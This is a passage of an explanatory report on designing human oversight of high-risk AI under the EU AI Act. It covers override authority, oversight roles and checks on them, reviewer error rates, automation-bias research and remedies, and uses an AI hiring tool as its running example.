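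Content moderation needs the opposite balance. Laux reports that, as of 2022, Meta removed most violating posts automatically and sent a smaller number to human moderators. Users could appeal to a separate Oversight Board, which that year decided to restore a cartoon about the Colombian police. Letting software act first is defensible where a platform can quickly restore a post. It is much less defensible for a post about tomorrow's election, because restoring it next week would be too late. A platform should therefore sort posts by how soon a mistake can no longer be corrected, as well as by the software's confidence score.

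### Should a person always be able to override?

Article 14 requires that overseers have the power to override the system, "as appropriate and proportionate". Aircraft manufacturers have long disagreed about whether pilots should always have that power.

Airbus brought its computerised flight controls into wide use with the A320 in 1988. In normal operation, the computers block commands that would take the aircraft beyond set limits, such as a bank of 67 degrees. Boeing (2000) took the opposite view, that pilots should have final authority. According to Aviation Today (1999), warnings sound and the controls become heavier as a Boeing pilot nears a limit, but she can still exceed it. Laux calls the two approaches "hard" and "soft" automation.

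Hard limits can prevent a frightened pilot from pulling so sharply that she stalls or damages the aircraft. Soft limits let her override them, which she may need to do to avoid hitting the ground. Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who evaluated aircraft for a pilots' union, accepted that excessive force can harm an aircraft but observed that its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

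Accident figures don't show whether hard or soft limits are safer. Airbus (2023) reports 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with such protection. But these aircraft are also newer in other ways, and Airbus counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among them, so the figure isn't evidence that hard limits are safer than soft ones. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of cockpit research, finds very low accident rates for both manufacturers and too few accidents to compare the designs reliably.

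Hard automation can injure people when its data is wrong. In 2008, the computers of an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 responded to false sensor readings by pitching the aircraft down, injuring at least 119 people, according to the Australian investigators' report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011). The command lasted less than two seconds, hardly long enough for a pilot to use an override even if one had existed. It was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, and Airbus redesigned the software. Far more people died in the 737 MAX crashes than were injured on flight 72, although the 737 MAX pilots had the means to stop their software.

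A compromise between human and automated control brings its own problems. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a system, tested on an F-16 fighter, that gradually replaced the pilot's commands with safe ones as the aircraft neared a limit. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. The team could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot, but chose to preserve his authority.

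Hard automation is difficult to reconcile with Article 14. Laux thinks it could still be lawful for some steps in a complex system, because oversight is meant to serve safety. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed telling overseers not to interfere when doing so would increase the risks, but the final Act omits this instruction.

It makes sense to treat an override that reduces danger differently from one that increases it. Anyone on duty should be able to put the system into a safer state. Going past a safety limit can reasonably require a second person, or be impossible where the limit rests on well-tested physics and there is no time for discussion. In hiring, by contrast, an applicant who scores 38 percent may still do the job well, so it would be indefensible for software to stop a recruiter from inviting her to interview. The software could reasonably require the recruiter to open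 her file before rejecting her.

### When "it depends" becomes an excuse

An organisation could use any of these characteristics to justify weak oversight. Langer and colleagues warn that organisations can later defend whatever they did as the "best possible" option.

To prevent this, the organisation should start from a strict default. For a high-risk system, a reasonable default is that a competent person examines the underlying material before the output takes effect, with enough time to form her own view and the power to change the result. Before departing from this default, the organisation should state in its record of choices which fact about the setting justifies the departure and what it will do instead.

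"Because of high volumes, we review a sample" fails this test. A better statement would be: "We invite applicants who score above 80 without checking their scores first, because a mistaken invitation wastes an hour of our time and does the applicant no harm. We check 20 of these scores each round and will end the practice if more than four are wrong." This is specific enough for an inspector to dispute. She might object that a mistaken invitation takes an interview place from somebody else, and the employer would have to answer that objection.

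High volume is an especially questionable reason for lighter review. It raises the cost of review but doesn't make an error any less harmful to the person affected, and the organisation partly controls it by deciding how widely to use the system. A shortage of reviewers is an even weaker reason, because it results from a budget decision. In the staffing example, three reviewers can properly examine 270 outputs a day. If the setting calls for a person to check every output before it is used, an organisation that will pay for only three reviewers should use the system for 270 cases a day, not 2,000.

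## Assign oversight roles and put checks on them

An employer that has a person check every low score also has to choose that person and decide who will check their work. Laux recommends designing these roles on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He borrows the idea from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and juries exist partly because people don't fully trust officials to behave well unobserved.

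### Two kinds of overseer and two ways to fail

In his terms, a recruiter who weighs a fit score before choosing whom to invite is a first-degree overseer, and a member of an appeals panel is a second-degree overseer.

Developers can influence initial decisions too, for example by setting the fraud score at which software rejects card payments. Once such a fully automated system is running, the deployer may be able to do little more than switch it off. Laux thinks Article 14 would require very little if a stop button were enough to satisfy it.

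Both kinds of overseer can fail through lack of competence, which includes ordinary human bias as well as missing skills. They can also fail through wrong incentives, such as boredom, time pressure or money. This gives four areas of concern, shown here with invented examples from hiring.

| | Lack of competence | Wrong incentives |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree overseer | A: the recruiter doesn't realise that a garbled transcript lowered a score | C: the recruiter's bonus depends on how many files she closes |
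| Second-degree overseer | B: the auditor knows employment law but can't compare selection rates statistically | D: the auditor wants the employer to hire her again next year |

A remedy for one failure may do nothing for the other. A recruiter whose bonus rewards speed will still rush after a course on automation bias, and if her employer removes the bonus, she still won't know how a bad transcript affects a score. Different roles also need different skills. A doctor who uses an AI system to choose treatments must know medicine, while someone who audits that system for bias may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education.

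Appeals reviewers and recruiters may also have different biases. Laux cites experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, though the effect was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. An appeals reviewer compares the algorithm with another person's judgement, so Laux suspects that an untrained reviewer may side with the software more readily than an untrained recruiter would. He is extrapolating from general research on advice, but his suspicion is still a good enough reason to hide the score from an appeals panel until its members have formed a view.

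### What the final Act changed

Laux analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal and the amendments the Council and the Parliament had suggested by mid-2023. The proposal mentioned overseers' competence, training and authority only in a recital. Article 26(2) of the final Act requires deployers to ensure all three, along with "necessary support". An employer therefore has a legal reason to address a recruiter's lack of skill and, to some extent, her lack of time. But the Act has no rule about bonuses or other rewards that encourage overseers to agree with a system.

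The Parliament also wanted developers to make a thorough investigation possible after an incident. Article 14 doesn't include that amendment, so it remains unclear whether the article covers second-degree oversight. The proposal gave people no right to complain about a system that had harmed them, but Article 85 of the final Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The proposal already required two people to confirm a biometric match, and the final text of Article 14(5) adds that they must do so "separately".

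### Whether deciding counts as overseeing

In 2023, Laux treated a recruiter who decides with the help of an AI tool as a first-degree overseer. Writing with Baum in 2026, he no longer counts taking part in each decision as oversight. They compare a person in the loop, whose approval the process needs, to a gate. They compare an overseer, who stands outside the process, to a switch.

| What the recruiter does | 2023 taxonomy | 2026 taxonomy |
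|---|---|---|
| Decides on each applicant after seeing the score | First-degree oversight | Part of the process, not oversight |
| Can stop an automatic rejection before it goes out | First-degree oversight | Oversight in real time |
| Reviews last month's rejections and has the settings changed | Second-degree oversight | Oversight after the event |
| Sets limits in advance and revises them as results come in | First-degree influence, which counts as oversight in some cases | "Anticipatory" control, which counts as oversight if the person meets their definition of an overseer |

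The later taxonomy has the practical advantage that an employer can't name the person who makes the decisions as the only check on them. It also explains how an overseer can do her job well without intervening, by watching attentively enough that she would have caught a bad decision.

But Baum and Laux don't try to interpret the Act's terms, and the Act may well be broader. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard a system's output in a particular case. A recruiter who decides on applicants does this routinely, so an authority could easily treat her as an overseer. The cautious course is to give her the competence, authority and support that Article 26(2) requires, and to have someone else check the results.

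Where one person has to do both jobs, Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight into layers. Real-time oversight covers individual decisions, systemic oversight covers patterns across many decisions, and compliance oversight covers legal and internal rules. People elsewhere in the organisation can then provide the detachment that the person on the front line lacks. The system can also help by showing that person where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

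Reviewers can lose their critical distance from a tool as they gain experience with it. Baum and Laux describe a clinician overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care who gradually comes to think of danger in the terms set by the system's predictions, even when she overrules them. A recruiter who has read fit scores for three years might similarly come to favour candidates the tool would rate highly, even without seeing their scores. At least one reviewer should therefore not work with the tool every day.

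### Six principles of institutionalised distrust

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust democracies because democracies build distrust into their institutions. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for AI oversight. He wrote the six mainly for public bodies but thinks they can be relevant to companies. The table gives the effects he expects but hasn't measured.

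| Principle | Effect on lack of competence | Effect on wrong incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Helps | Helps |
| Periodical mandates (second-degree only) | May make it worse | Helps |
| Collective decisions | May help | Helps |
| Limited competence of institutions (second-degree only) | May help | Helps |
| Justiciability and accountability | Helps | Helps |
| Transparency | Helps | Helps |

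Justification means giving reasons, with evidence, for using the system and for believing that its overseers can do their job. The head of personnel could write down these reasons before the first recruitment round and attach the results of a trial in which recruiters looked for known errors. A trial run at a normal workload can reveal bad incentives as well as missing skills. This takes staff time, and the result may be unwelcome. Laux also warns that such evidence can create an illusion of certainty about contested values such as fairness.

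Under the principle of periodical mandates, an auditor serves for a fixed term and then another takes over. Rotation is meant to stop her from going easy on a client to win the next contract, but it also means she leaves just when she has come to know the system well.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the conflict. Suppose an auditor finds 40 percent of a system's faults in her first year, 60 percent in her second and 70 percent in every later year. With a new auditor every year, the rate stays at 40 percent. Three-year terms average 57 percent and six-year terms 63 percent. But if she grows close to the client and leaves out a fifth of her findings from the fourth year on, the six-year average drops to 56 percent, just below the three-year average.

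Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence. An employer could also pay the outgoing auditor to spend a month with her successor. Neither helps much if only two firms in the country can audit the tool.

A group is harder to corrupt or pressure than one person, which is one reason for having twelve jurors. A group may also notice more, because its members have different experience. Laux is less sure of this benefit, since members can follow whoever speaks first or amplify each other's mistakes. An employer that sets up a panel should have its members write down their verdicts before they talk, and should decide in advance whether a majority is enough. Each added member also takes more staff time, so a 12-minute interview watched by three recruiters takes 36 minutes of it.

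"Limited competence of institutions" means limiting each institution's powers, not its skill, so that nobody controls all of the oversight. For example, an employer could let its compliance officer stop the tool but not choose applicants, and let its personnel department choose applicants but not restart the tool after the officer stops it. Decisions then take longer, and the two sides will sometimes deadlock. The employer also has to pay for expertise on both sides, because a department that doesn't understand the tool will defer to one that does.

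Laux suggests that competition between oversight providers could help keep them in check. That is doubtful if the organisation under review chooses its own auditor, because auditors could compete by being lenient. It would be safer for the board or an authority to choose the auditor.

Justiciability and accountability mean that a rejected applicant can take a complaint to somebody with the power to act on it, such as an appeals panel, an authority or a court. Successful appeals show what recruiters are missing, and the possibility of an appeal gives recruiters a reason to be careful. If one in 20 of 370 rejected applicants appealed and each appeal took half an hour, the panel would need a little over nine hours per round. But the applicant needs to know enough to bring a case, and she can only get the job if it is still open.

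Laux also considers liability claims against overseers who fail on purpose or through negligence. These could easily backfire, because a recruiter who might have to pay for wrongly overruling the tool, but not for wrongly following it, would follow it more often. She would also be even easier to blame for faults she can't fix.

To make its oversight transparent, an organisation should disclose whether a person is really involved, which AI tools help them and how well overseers did in tests. Some companies have a reason to hide whether a person is involved, as Laux shows with chatbots that imitate human pauses and tics. An employer, for example, could tell applicants that a recruiter watches every low-scoring interview, and publish how many low-scoring applicants it invited last year. That figure may embarrass the employer. The employer also has to explain it to lay readers rather than just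 release a spreadsheet.

### Whether a second reviewer helps

The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match is an example of collective decision-making. Laux found no reason in the proposal for choosing two. He thought the rule might guard against bad incentives, but that a group of two is almost always too small to judge better than its members would alone. If competence were the aim, he would add a third person.

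Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If two reviewers judge independently, both confirm 4 percent of them (20 percent of 20 percent). If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time, the rate is 20 percent in those cases and 4 percent in the rest, an average of 12 percent.

An organisation that requires two confirmations also rejects more true matches. If each reviewer confirms 95 percent of them, two independent reviewers both confirm about 90 percent, so the organisation rejects about 10 percent. The table applies these rates to 1,000 matches, of which 900 are true and 100 are false.

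| Arrangement | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must confirm | 4 of 100 | 88 of 900 |
| Two reviewers, the second copying half the time | 12 of 100 | 66 of 900 |
| Three independent reviewers, majority decides | 10 of 100 | 7 of 900 |

Compared with two independent reviewers, a majority of three rejects far fewer true matches but accepts more than twice as many false ones. Whether Laux's third person is an improvement therefore depends on which error does more harm. Before an arrest, a false match is the worse error, so two independent reviewers would be preferable. If an automatic office gate needs reviewers at all, a majority of three might be more sensible, because a false rejection sends an employee to the reception desk.

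"Separately" in Article 14(5) presumably requires at least hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second. That prevents copying, but it doesn't make their errors independent. If 20 of the 100 false matches show people so alike that anyone would confirm them, and nobody would confirm the other 80, each reviewer still wrongly confirms 20 percent, but now the second catches none of the first's mistakes. An organisation should therefore give its reviewers different information where it can, for example by having one compare the faces while the other checks where the person was at the time.

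Two good reviewers can't make a bad system reliable either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that Detroit's police chief admitted his department's face-recognition system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, 1,000 matches would include 960 false ones and 40 true ones. Two fully independent reviewers with the error rates above would confirm 38 of the false matches and 36 of the true ones, so more than half of the confirmed matches would still identify the wrong person.

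### Show that oversight works before adopting the system

Green argues that governments shouldn't use human oversight to make up for an algorithm they don't trust. He surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, and found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism doesn't extend to audits.

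Green finds none of the three approaches reliable. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. Giving people discretion to override an algorithm often makes decisions worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and detained more people as a result. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies that require "meaningful" oversight defines it, and explanations, a popular way to provide it, sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more. But Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

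Green also argues that oversight makes a bad purchase look responsible. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a clearly wrong face match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green puts more of the responsibility on the chief and the vendors, who had chosen a technology with known weaknesses on Black faces for a largely Black city.

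Oversight can also leave a system's purpose unclear, as in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. The state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided that the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that can't change any has no purpose. Likewise, if an employer's fit scores make no difference, as it tells applicants, it should stop paying for them.

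Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must make the case for an algorithm before adopting it for high-stakes decisions, starting with a written justification.

1. The agency checks whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that it would be unacceptable even with perfect accuracy. Green puts police face recognition in this group.
2. It asks how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm can largely make decisions that require little discretion. If the decision requires much discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people should decide alone by default, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.
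3. If people and the algorithm are to work together, developers first study lay people using it in a laboratory, and then developers and the agency study the staff who would use it. The agency also plans how it will monitor them after adoption.

The agency then publishes the justification and waits for democratic approval. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council decides after discussing the department's report at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead invite public comments and respond to them, as US agencies already do when they make regulations. Throughout, the agency has the burden of proving that oversight works.

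Hiring requires a good deal of discretion, so under this scheme a city government could use a hiring tool, even an accurate one, only if experiments showed that its recruiters made better choices with the tool than without it. The AI Act is less strict. Article 27 requires public bodies and certain other organisations, but not most private employers, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight before first use. It doesn't require them to show that the oversight works or to get anyone's approval.

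Cost is the obvious objection to testing. Langer and colleagues describe a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. Suppose 20 recruiters each assess 30 recorded interviews of 12 minutes. That takes 120 hours, or €5,400 at €45 an hour. This is 11 cents per applicant for an employer with 50,000 applicants a year, but €27 per applicant for a warehouse with 200. The warehouse also doesn't have 20 recruiters.

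The developer could run one trial and share the results with all its customers. This would be weaker evidence because, as Green notes, people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details. It would still be much better than nothing, and a small employer could add a short trial of its own. If an employer finds even this too expensive and uses the tool anyway, its applicants bear the risk.

Another objection is that delay can harm people. Recruiters without software also make biased decisions, and if a tool would have helped them, a year of experiments means another year of those decisions. Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than officials. A tool should therefore be compared with how staff decide now, and his experiments would make that comparison if they included a group working without the tool.

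The proposal is harder to apply to companies. Green says that much of his analysis also holds outside government, and a company can write a justification and run a trial as well as an agency can, but it has no city council to review them. In some countries a works council could review the plan, but it represents a company's staff and not job applicants. Publishing a summary of the trial would at least let applicants, unions and journalists criticise it. Companies will say that this exposes trade secrets, which is a fair reason to leave out the software's design but not the share of errors that recruiters caught.

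### Assign responsibility for the company's risks

Separate EU rules about who is responsible for risk apply to developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to meet the AI Act's duties on "systemic" risks, the large-scale harms specific to such models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only five to 15 companies would have these duties.

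In Commitment 8 of the code, companies agree to assign four responsibilities.

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or an independent body, which watches how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research. They have to manage it and lead the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products.
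- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

A company that follows all four as described is presumed to have met this part of the commitment, and smaller companies can use simpler versions. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk. One suggested sign of such a culture is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification.

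Keeping the risk officer out of product development is sensible, because an executive who needs a launch to succeed is badly placed to judge its dangers. It is hard to tell from outside how well companies do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety frameworks and gave Anthropic 49 percent for risk governance, OpenAI 35, Microsoft 25 and Amazon 21. These scores reflect what the companies wrote down, so a low score could mean weak governance or just a document with little detail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is also no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so an auditor can confirm that the right committee met but not that it decided well.

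"Oversight" in this code means that a board supervises how a company manages risk, not that anyone examines what a system produces for a particular person. A board committee could meet every month and never learn that somebody missed out on an interview because of a garbled transcript, while a recruiter who catches every such transcript could have no idea whether the developer of the underlying model takes reckless risks. The code also covers models and not the systems that other companies build with them, so an employer can't meet Article 26(2) by buying a hiring tool based on a model from a developer that follows the code, though it can still copy the code's division of labour.

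### A role chart for the hiring tool

The chart below shows how a medium-sized employer could assign oversight roles. The recruiter makes the decisions, and the others check her, the tool or the company.

| Role | Task | Power | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Watches low-scoring interviews and decides whom to invite | Disregard any score without asking permission | Second recruiter |
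| Second recruiter (real-time oversight) | Assesses a sample of planned rejections without seeing the score or the first verdict | Hold a rejection before it goes out | Compliance officer |
| Technician (systemic oversight) | Watches audio quality, transcription errors and scores across applicants | Pause scoring immediately | Compliance officer |
| Compliance officer (compliance oversight) | Compares results between groups and investigates complaints | Keep the tool off until someone fixes a fault | Outside auditor |
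| Appeals reviewer (second-degree oversight) | Reconsiders applicants who contest a rejection | Put an applicant back in the running | Compliance officer |
| Head of personnel (risk owner) | Runs the procedure, assigns staff and records the reasons for each choice | Withdraw the tool, but not restart it alone after a stop | Board |
| Outside auditor (assurance) | Examines each year whether these roles work in practice | Report directly to the board | Board, which appoints a new auditor every three years |
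| Board (oversight of the company's risk) | Reads the audits and sets the budget | Replace the tool or the people in charge | Authorities and courts |

Suppose the technician finds that recordings from one model of phone score 20 points lower than the rest. She pauses scoring the same day, and the recruiters watch interviews without scores in the meantime. The compliance officer identifies which applicants the fault has harmed, tells the developer and decides when scoring may resume. The head of personnel, whose own targets depend on filling vacancies quickly, can press for a decision but can't restart scoring herself.

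A company with a dozen staff can't give each of the eight roles to a different person. Its owner can act as both head of personnel and board, and its recruiter may also have to watch the audio warnings. But the recruiter shouldn't hear appeals against her own rejections, and whoever most wants the vacancy filled shouldn't decide alone when to restart the tool. If nobody else is available, the company could pay an outside reviewer for one day a quarter, who could watch 30 of the interviews that ended in rejection in six hours.

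## Choose, equip and support the overseers

Under the role chart above, a recruiter may disregard any score without asking permission. She may still follow a score she should disregard, because she can't see what went wrong, is too tired to look or expects trouble from her manager. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks reliably. An employer can influence all four through the people it picks and the way it treats them.

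### Four conditions for an effective overseer

- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a right to object if her manager always ignores the objection.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it. A recruiter needn't understand the mathematics of the scoring model, but she must be able to find out that a transcript is garbled.
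- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, and so can work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks, while giving other interests their due. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use his power to push down applicants of colour.

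Each condition can be met to different degrees. Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough in a given setting, so their account doesn't settle what "necessary" competence or support means in Article 26(2) of the AI Act.

They also argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. By that standard, a recruiter who has forty seconds per file and can't open the recording isn't morally responsible for the errors she misses, even if her job description assigns her that responsibility. The courts may judge her legal responsibility differently. An employer can use the three conditions to check whether it has built a moral crumple zone.

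The Act has rough counterparts to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but Sterz and colleagues find little that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law deals with what people do. An employer could give its recruiters every control and training course the Act calls for and still pay them in a way that discourages checking.

### How people use AI advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment similar to the hiring example, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a lending game, and the professionals earned more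 when they chose someone who had done well.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which model they had and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

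The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Yet the generic model made them less likely to choose women and Italians. Professionals without AI had favoured women, and the fair model removed that preference but not their preference for Germans.

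Gaudeul and colleagues interpret these results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Employers should worry about both, since the same people ignored useful advice and absorbed some of the discrimination. However, adding up numbers is a poor substitute for doing a job, and the professionals never watched an interview. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

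Doctors have followed wrong advice far more closely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. A real product that was wrong in 30 percent of cases would probably lose its users' trust, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen in a hospital.

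Some of the older evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about getting the answer right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. In five of the nine, online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, did tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did tasks similar to their usual work found a much weaker effect or none. The mammography experiment is an exception, so expertise and a familiar task reduce the bias but don't eliminate it.

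The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. If accepting a fit score takes one click but overruling it requires filling in a form, the employer should expect fewer corrections.

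In public administration, reliance on a tool can change over time. A 2018 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then returned to their earlier habits. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research on front-line officials who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. Such officials would offer little protection against AI errors that matched their own views.

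### From the 2024 meta-analysis to newer trials

The 2024 review in *Nature Human Behaviour* covered more than a hundred studies and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The systems studied are now old, but Wilson and colleagues point to a pattern in the review that may hold for longer than the average result. Combining people and AI improved performance where the AI was no better than the people, and reduced it where the AI was better. So as systems improve, a person who overrules them on a hunch is likely to do more damage.

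A 2026 trial suggests that how people and AI work together can prevent some of the loss. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs and comment on the differences. Doctors who answered first scored 75 percent with ordinary resources and 82 percent after consulting the AI. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85 percent. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an unmodified model had not significantly improved doctors' scores.

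The AI alone scored 87 percent, which wasn't significantly different from the doctors' scores when they used it. The doctors therefore made good use of its advice, but the trial doesn't show that they were good at catching its mistakes. Among the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36 percent of cases after they consulted it and got worse in 8 percent. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of work with language models that found possible benefits, depending on the task, but much uncertainty.

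### Whom to choose and what to give them

Experience is a sensible starting point when choosing overseers. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less prone to automation bias, though *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* says a result from so small a sample needs confirmation. But professional experience didn't remove bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italian ones. An employer could therefore pair recruiters whose preferences are likely to differ.

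Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing people for bias before appointing them. For the hiring tool, each prospective overseer could assess 20 old interviews, some with sound scores and some with faulty ones. The employer would then choose people who kept the sound scores and overruled the faulty ones. It shouldn't rely on volunteers who love the tool, given what the labelling experiment found about favourable attitudes, or on how sure people feel. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians using a diagnostic tool were right 62.5 percent of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40 percent when it was wrong, but that their confidence didn't follow the tool's accuracy.

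A recruiter's authority depends on whether her decisions stand, so a manager should have to watch the interview before reversing one. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates but also correct unfairness, which may mean inviting people who look less suitable. The employer has to say which duty comes first, because otherwise she will probably do what she thinks the company wants. A useful instruction would be specific, such as "disregard the score if a transcription error could have changed the meaning of an answer".

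Overseers' schedules have to allow for limited attention as well as the number of files. In the earlier example, 150 low-scoring interviews took 30 hours to watch. One recruiter could watch them in four days of seven and a half hours. Two recruiters watching for four hours a day would also finish within four days, in the same total hours, and could spend the rest of each day on other work. Four hours is a guess, which the employer should check by seeing whether recruiters miss more faults late in a session.

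The job should also be bearable. Sterz and colleagues recommend giving overseers variety, some autonomy, work they find significant and feedback on results. Without these, overseers may stop trying, or overrule the system just to feel needed. Feedback can be as simple as telling recruiters that an applicant they reinstated got the job, which gives them a reason to keep checking the system's rejections.

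The way an employer pays recruiters can undo all of this. Paying them per file puts them in the same position as the crowd workers. A bonus for each overruled score would encourage them to overrule sound scores. Paying for accuracy is difficult because the employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. A fixed salary, with hours set aside for checking, is the least risky choice.

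Recruiters also need protection from reprisal, even in mild forms such as extra paperwork. An overseer who must file a report whenever she overrules a system may let a bad output pass because she fears she can't justify her objection. The employer could ask for a one-line reason for every decision on a low score, whether she accepts or overrules it. It should also leave the number of scores she overrules out of her appraisal, and let her take a dispute to the compliance officer instead of her manager. Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A recruiter who only disagrees with a score hasn't reported a breach, so she depends on her employer's own rules.

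### Which remedies work

Warning overseers about automation bias is the easiest remedy, but little evidence supports it. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues warned about the discriminatory model followed it as often as others followed the fair one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which even experts followed wrong AI advice after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

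A proper course may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, while those offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3 percent. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that the course didn't prevent the errors from lowering their scores. An inspector can easily confirm that an employer held a course, but Bauer rightly calls such procedure "a poor proxy" for ability.

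Practising on the system's actual mistakes is more promising. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see a system's errors in training can get better at spotting them later. A recruiter could practise on ten recordings with known transcription faults, which would teach her more about this tool than a lecture on cognitive bias. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends similar drills for doctors, along with a pause when the AI's advice conflicts with what they find at the bedside. It doesn't test either measure.

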